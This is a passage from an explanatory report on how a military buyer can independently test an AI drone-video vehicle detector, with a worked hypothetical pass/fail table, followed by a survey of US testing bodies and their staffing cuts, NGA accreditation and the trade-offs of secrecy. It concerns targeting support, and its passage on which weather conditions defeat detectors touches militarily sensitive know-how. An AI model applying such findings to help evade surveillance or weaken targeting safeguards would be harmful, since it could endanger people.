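US military testers have a similar rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates a test set that developers and testers share from an "independent test dataset" that developers never receive. The independent set must share no items with the training data. It has to represent real operations, contain some unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. The manual permits synthetic data in this set, which is a weakness for drone video, given how much worse detectors did in real haze than in artificial haze.

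### Labelling it and measuring agreement

Two people who don't work for the supplier label the footage separately, without seeing the detector's output. Suppose one marks 104 vehicles in a batch, the other marks 98, and 95 vehicles appear in both sets. Scoring one set against the other gives an F1 of 94%. A third person then settles the 12 vehicles that only one of them marked.

The counts also give a rough estimate of how many vehicles both labellers missed. The first labeller marked nine that the second missed, and the second marked three that the first missed. If their misses are unrelated, the estimate is 9 × 3 ÷ 95, or about 0.3. But labellers tend to miss the same tiny or half-hidden vehicles, so the real number is probably higher.

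Agreement on labels needs a correction for chance. Suppose a test also asked whether each vehicle was civilian or military, and both labellers called 90% of them civilian. They would agree on 82% of vehicles even if they assigned the labels at random. If they actually agreed on 91%, they would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of this, would be 0.5:

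kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa that low would mean that the labels can't support a precise score for telling military vehicles from civilian ones.

In fog, labellers need a source other than the drone video. If 100 vehicles pass and the labellers can make out only 80, a detector that finds 72 of those 80 and none of the others appears to have a recall of 90%, though its real recall is 72%. The buyer in the example therefore puts a camera beside each road to record every vehicle that passes.

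### Freezing the system and running it

Before the test, the supplier delivers the software with a single confidence threshold for use in all weather. The tester records the version and a checksum, which is a short code, calculated from the software file, that changes if anyone alters the file. For an open-vocabulary detector or a chat model, the tester also records the prompt, the image size, the frame rate and the settings that control randomness. If the supplier can't fix the version of an online model, the result applies only to the day of the test.

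The supplier's staff may help install the system but shouldn't operate it during the test. The tester runs it on the computer the unit will use, because suppliers often shrink a model to fit a small processor. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers have to consider how this compression affects the model.

Our hypothetical detector gives the same boxes each time it runs on the same video, so one full run and a short repeat are enough. A chat model's answers can vary, so it needs several runs, with the average as its score. Running a model five times on 60 vehicles gives a better estimate of how it does on those 60, but the sample size is still 60, not 300.

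The tester counts every frame, including those where the software crashes or returns no result, and any vehicles in those frames count as misses. The test plan should list beforehand any failures, such as a camera fault, that cannot fairly be blamed on the detector. Otherwise the supplier will have a strong incentive to find excuses for its worst results.

### The result

| Condition | Vehicles found, of 100 | 95% interval | False alarms in 10 hours | Result |
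|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97 | 92–99% | 31 | Pass |
| Rain | 93 | 86–97% | 48 | Pass |
| Snow | 89 | 81–94% | 74 | Fail |
| Fog | 72 | 63–80% | 12 | Fail |

The system fails, and the supplier has to withdraw the claim of "95% detection in all weather". The supplier may have believed the claim, since these same rates would have produced an overall recall of 96% if 90% of its test footage was shot in clear weather, 5% in rain, 3% in snow and 2% in fog.

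In snow, the system fell two vehicles short of the pass mark and also exceeded the limit on false alarms, so it could not have passed on this footage at any threshold. In fog, it raised few false alarms, so a lower threshold might help. The supplier could offer a separate fog setting for the retest, but the unit would then have to rely on someone to switch to it.

The buyer should also have analysts search the fog footage. If they find only 75 of the 100 vehicles, most of the difficulty comes from the fog, not the software. The claim still fails, because the supplier promised 95%, but the unit might reasonably buy the system or accept it at a lower price for clear weather and rain only. A good result in the table doesn't show whether the analysts and the software work well together, which needs a separate test.

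### Testing again after an update

Three months later, the supplier delivers a version trained on more footage of snow and fog. The tester films new snow and fog, because the supplier has learned a good deal about the old footage from the earlier results. The tester also runs the new version on the stored clear-weather footage to check that the update hasn't made it worse in those conditions.

On that clear footage, the old version found 97 vehicles and the new one found 93. Both scores come from the same vehicles, so the tester should compare them vehicle by vehicle. The new version found one vehicle the old one had missed, and missed five the old one had found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The new version passes, but the tester should look at the five vehicles that only the new version missed. If all five are white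 vans, the update may have taught the model to treat white shapes as snow.

Repeating the full test after every update would be slow, so a buyer can use a short test for small changes and the full one for a new model, camera or region. The contract should require the supplier to announce every change, including changes to a model it rents from another company.

### Who tests for the US military

US military testing has two main stages. Developmental testing checks during development whether a system meets its technical requirements. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it successfully in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* for the first stage in February 2025. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office required by Congress, oversees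 the second stage and issued the manual with the rule about independent test data.

That manual covers detectors trained on labelled images, but it excludes generative AI until test procedures for it "mature". Multimodal chat models such as Gemini are generative AI, so the December 2024 version of the manual, which contains the Pentagon's most detailed rules for operational testing of AI, doesn't apply to them. A buyer should check whether the manual has changed since then. If it hasn't, the buyer can still apply the same rule on independent data to these models.

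DOT&E has also become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the deployment of the best systems. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

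The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Posts for air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | – |

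The office has regained some posts but still has only about half as many as before. The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to almost six, then fell to just under four. That fall depends on the list of programmes having become shorter, for several reasons. A detector that an army buys as part of a small or fast-track programme may not be on the list.

DOT&E staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raises the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The cuts also affected the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that does much of the office's analysis. IDA's president told staff that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes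 weapons-testing office*. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The staff who warned GAO have an interest in keeping their office large. GAO does not report that a faulty system has reached troops because of the cuts, though undocumented faults are hard to count. In June 2026, DOT&E was still analysing whether it had enough staff.

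### The AI office and the mapping agency

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for Pentagon guidance on testing AI and helps develop common test tools. It has released free software for testing object detectors, which outsiders can also use. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts feared that the move would bury AI work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office move much more quickly.

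The office also has a strong interest in rapid adoption. In January 2026 it began leading seven high-priority AI projects, including GenAI.mil, according to Breaking Defense. By October 2026, a notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) described a "Super Intelligence Office", apparently the CDAO under a new name, that supports Maven and puts AI tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale". Such an office can have good testers, but a buyer shouldn't treat its approval as independent if it is also responsible for getting the product adopted.

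The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, began accrediting AI models in 2024. In its pilot, the agency judges "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", according to its *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024). In 2026 it invited companies to submit computer vision models in a campaign that ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). The process takes 90 days and may help companies win contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

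Judging a company's procedures is useful for software that changes often, because the verdict may still be useful when a new version arrives. But a unit can't learn from it how many vehicles the model will miss in video from its own drone. There appears to be no public list of the models that passed, or of their scores. A buyer who hears that a model is "NGA-accredited" should ask for the version, the type of imagery and the test results behind the accreditation.

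The agency's public figures are about speed. Its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress that its Maven programme produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users, and that military commands report finding objects up to 80% faster "in some cases". The 80% figure is the best case, not an average, and he gave no rate of misses or false alarms.

### Rules for weapons, and rules outside the US

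If a detector helps a weapon select targets, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, may also apply. It requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. In September 2025, a guidebook on testing autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) still covered the directive. Software that only draws boxes for an analyst may fall outside the directive, even if commanders later use those boxes to choose targets.

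Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable military AI, in November 2024. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for shared arrangements for testing AI across the alliance. These policies describe how members should test and govern AI, but a buyer still needs test results for the particular product. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) advises governments to test suppliers' claims independently, which matters most for smaller countries that might otherwise rely on the supplier's figures or on another army's decision to buy.

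A small force can do much of this itself. The hypothetical test needs one drone, a few roadside cameras, 400 vehicles and 40 hours of video. A university or a national laboratory could label the footage and run the software, as long as the supplier doesn't pay it or choose its staff. Countries that fly the same drone could share the cost and each contribute footage of their own terrain.

### Why militaries withhold results and field early

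There is good reason to keep test results secret. An enemy would learn from a table like the one above to move in fog, and would learn even more from results for particular vehicles, heights or camouflage nets. Probasco left details of the Maven Smart System out of her study because the US military still uses it. Footage can be as sensitive as scores, since it shows what a camera can see and where the drone flew.

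But secrecy also protects bad products and the officials who bought them. It can harm the software too, since classification, Pierson complains, often keeps developers from the images they need to retrain their models. Much could be published without helping an enemy, including who chose the footage, whether the supplier had already seen it, how many independent vehicles it contained and whether the system met its pass marks. The results for each condition could go to legislators and auditors with security clearance.

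The argument for fielding early is that waiting also has drawbacks. Pierson argues that approval processes freeze a model while the enemy's vehicles and camouflage change. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to fit its exercises. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

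That is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it doesn't measure how well the software detects vehicles. Soldiers can't report vehicles that neither they nor the software found, so even a fast cycle needs some independently labeled footage. Another risk is that the armed services might use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid certain tests, as DOT&E staff told GAO.

A force can shorten the delay that testing causes by filming and labelling footage before it chooses a supplier. Those steps take up most of the time. Once the footage is labelled, running a detector on it can take only hours. A unit that needs a system at once can field it for a limited use, such as searching video that nobody would otherwise watch, while the full test continues. It should set an end date, or the limited use may become permanent by default.

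### What outsiders can still check

A journalist or legislator can ask for the contract's pass marks, even when the results are secret. If the contract has none, the buyer had no agreed basis for rejecting the system. They can also ask who labelled the test vehicles, which version of the system the unit now uses and how many different vehicles the test included. An answer given in frames instead of vehicles suggests that the real sample was much smaller than the number given.

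Public documents help too. DOT&E still reports to Congress each year, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* came out in March 2026. If a detector or the weapon that carries it isn't in the report, an outsider can ask whether another body tested it. GAO's audit of the office, which relied on staffing data, documents and interviews, shows how much an outsider with legal access can learn, although it published no detection rates.

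Outsiders can also test commercial models directly. A newspaper with permission to fly a drone could film 60 vehicles at known positions, run the public version of a chat model on the video, and publish the footage, prompt and score. If the model found 20 of the 60, it would be unreliable on that kind of video. The result wouldn't apply to a modified military version, but it would give the supplier a reason to show how that version performs on the same footage.

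In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, Van Roo (2026) proposes tests for a broader question, whether general-purpose models improve targeting work. One would give analysts a fixed amount of time and compare their accuracy with and without the model. Another would check whether the model repeats the same kind of error in different situations, because reviewers can easily overlook a consistent bias. Van Roo worked on Maven and now runs a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, so he knows the work but has a commercial interest in it. His percentages for how much such models help are estimates, which the tests would replace with measurements. A military could run the tests on invented cases without revealing a real target.
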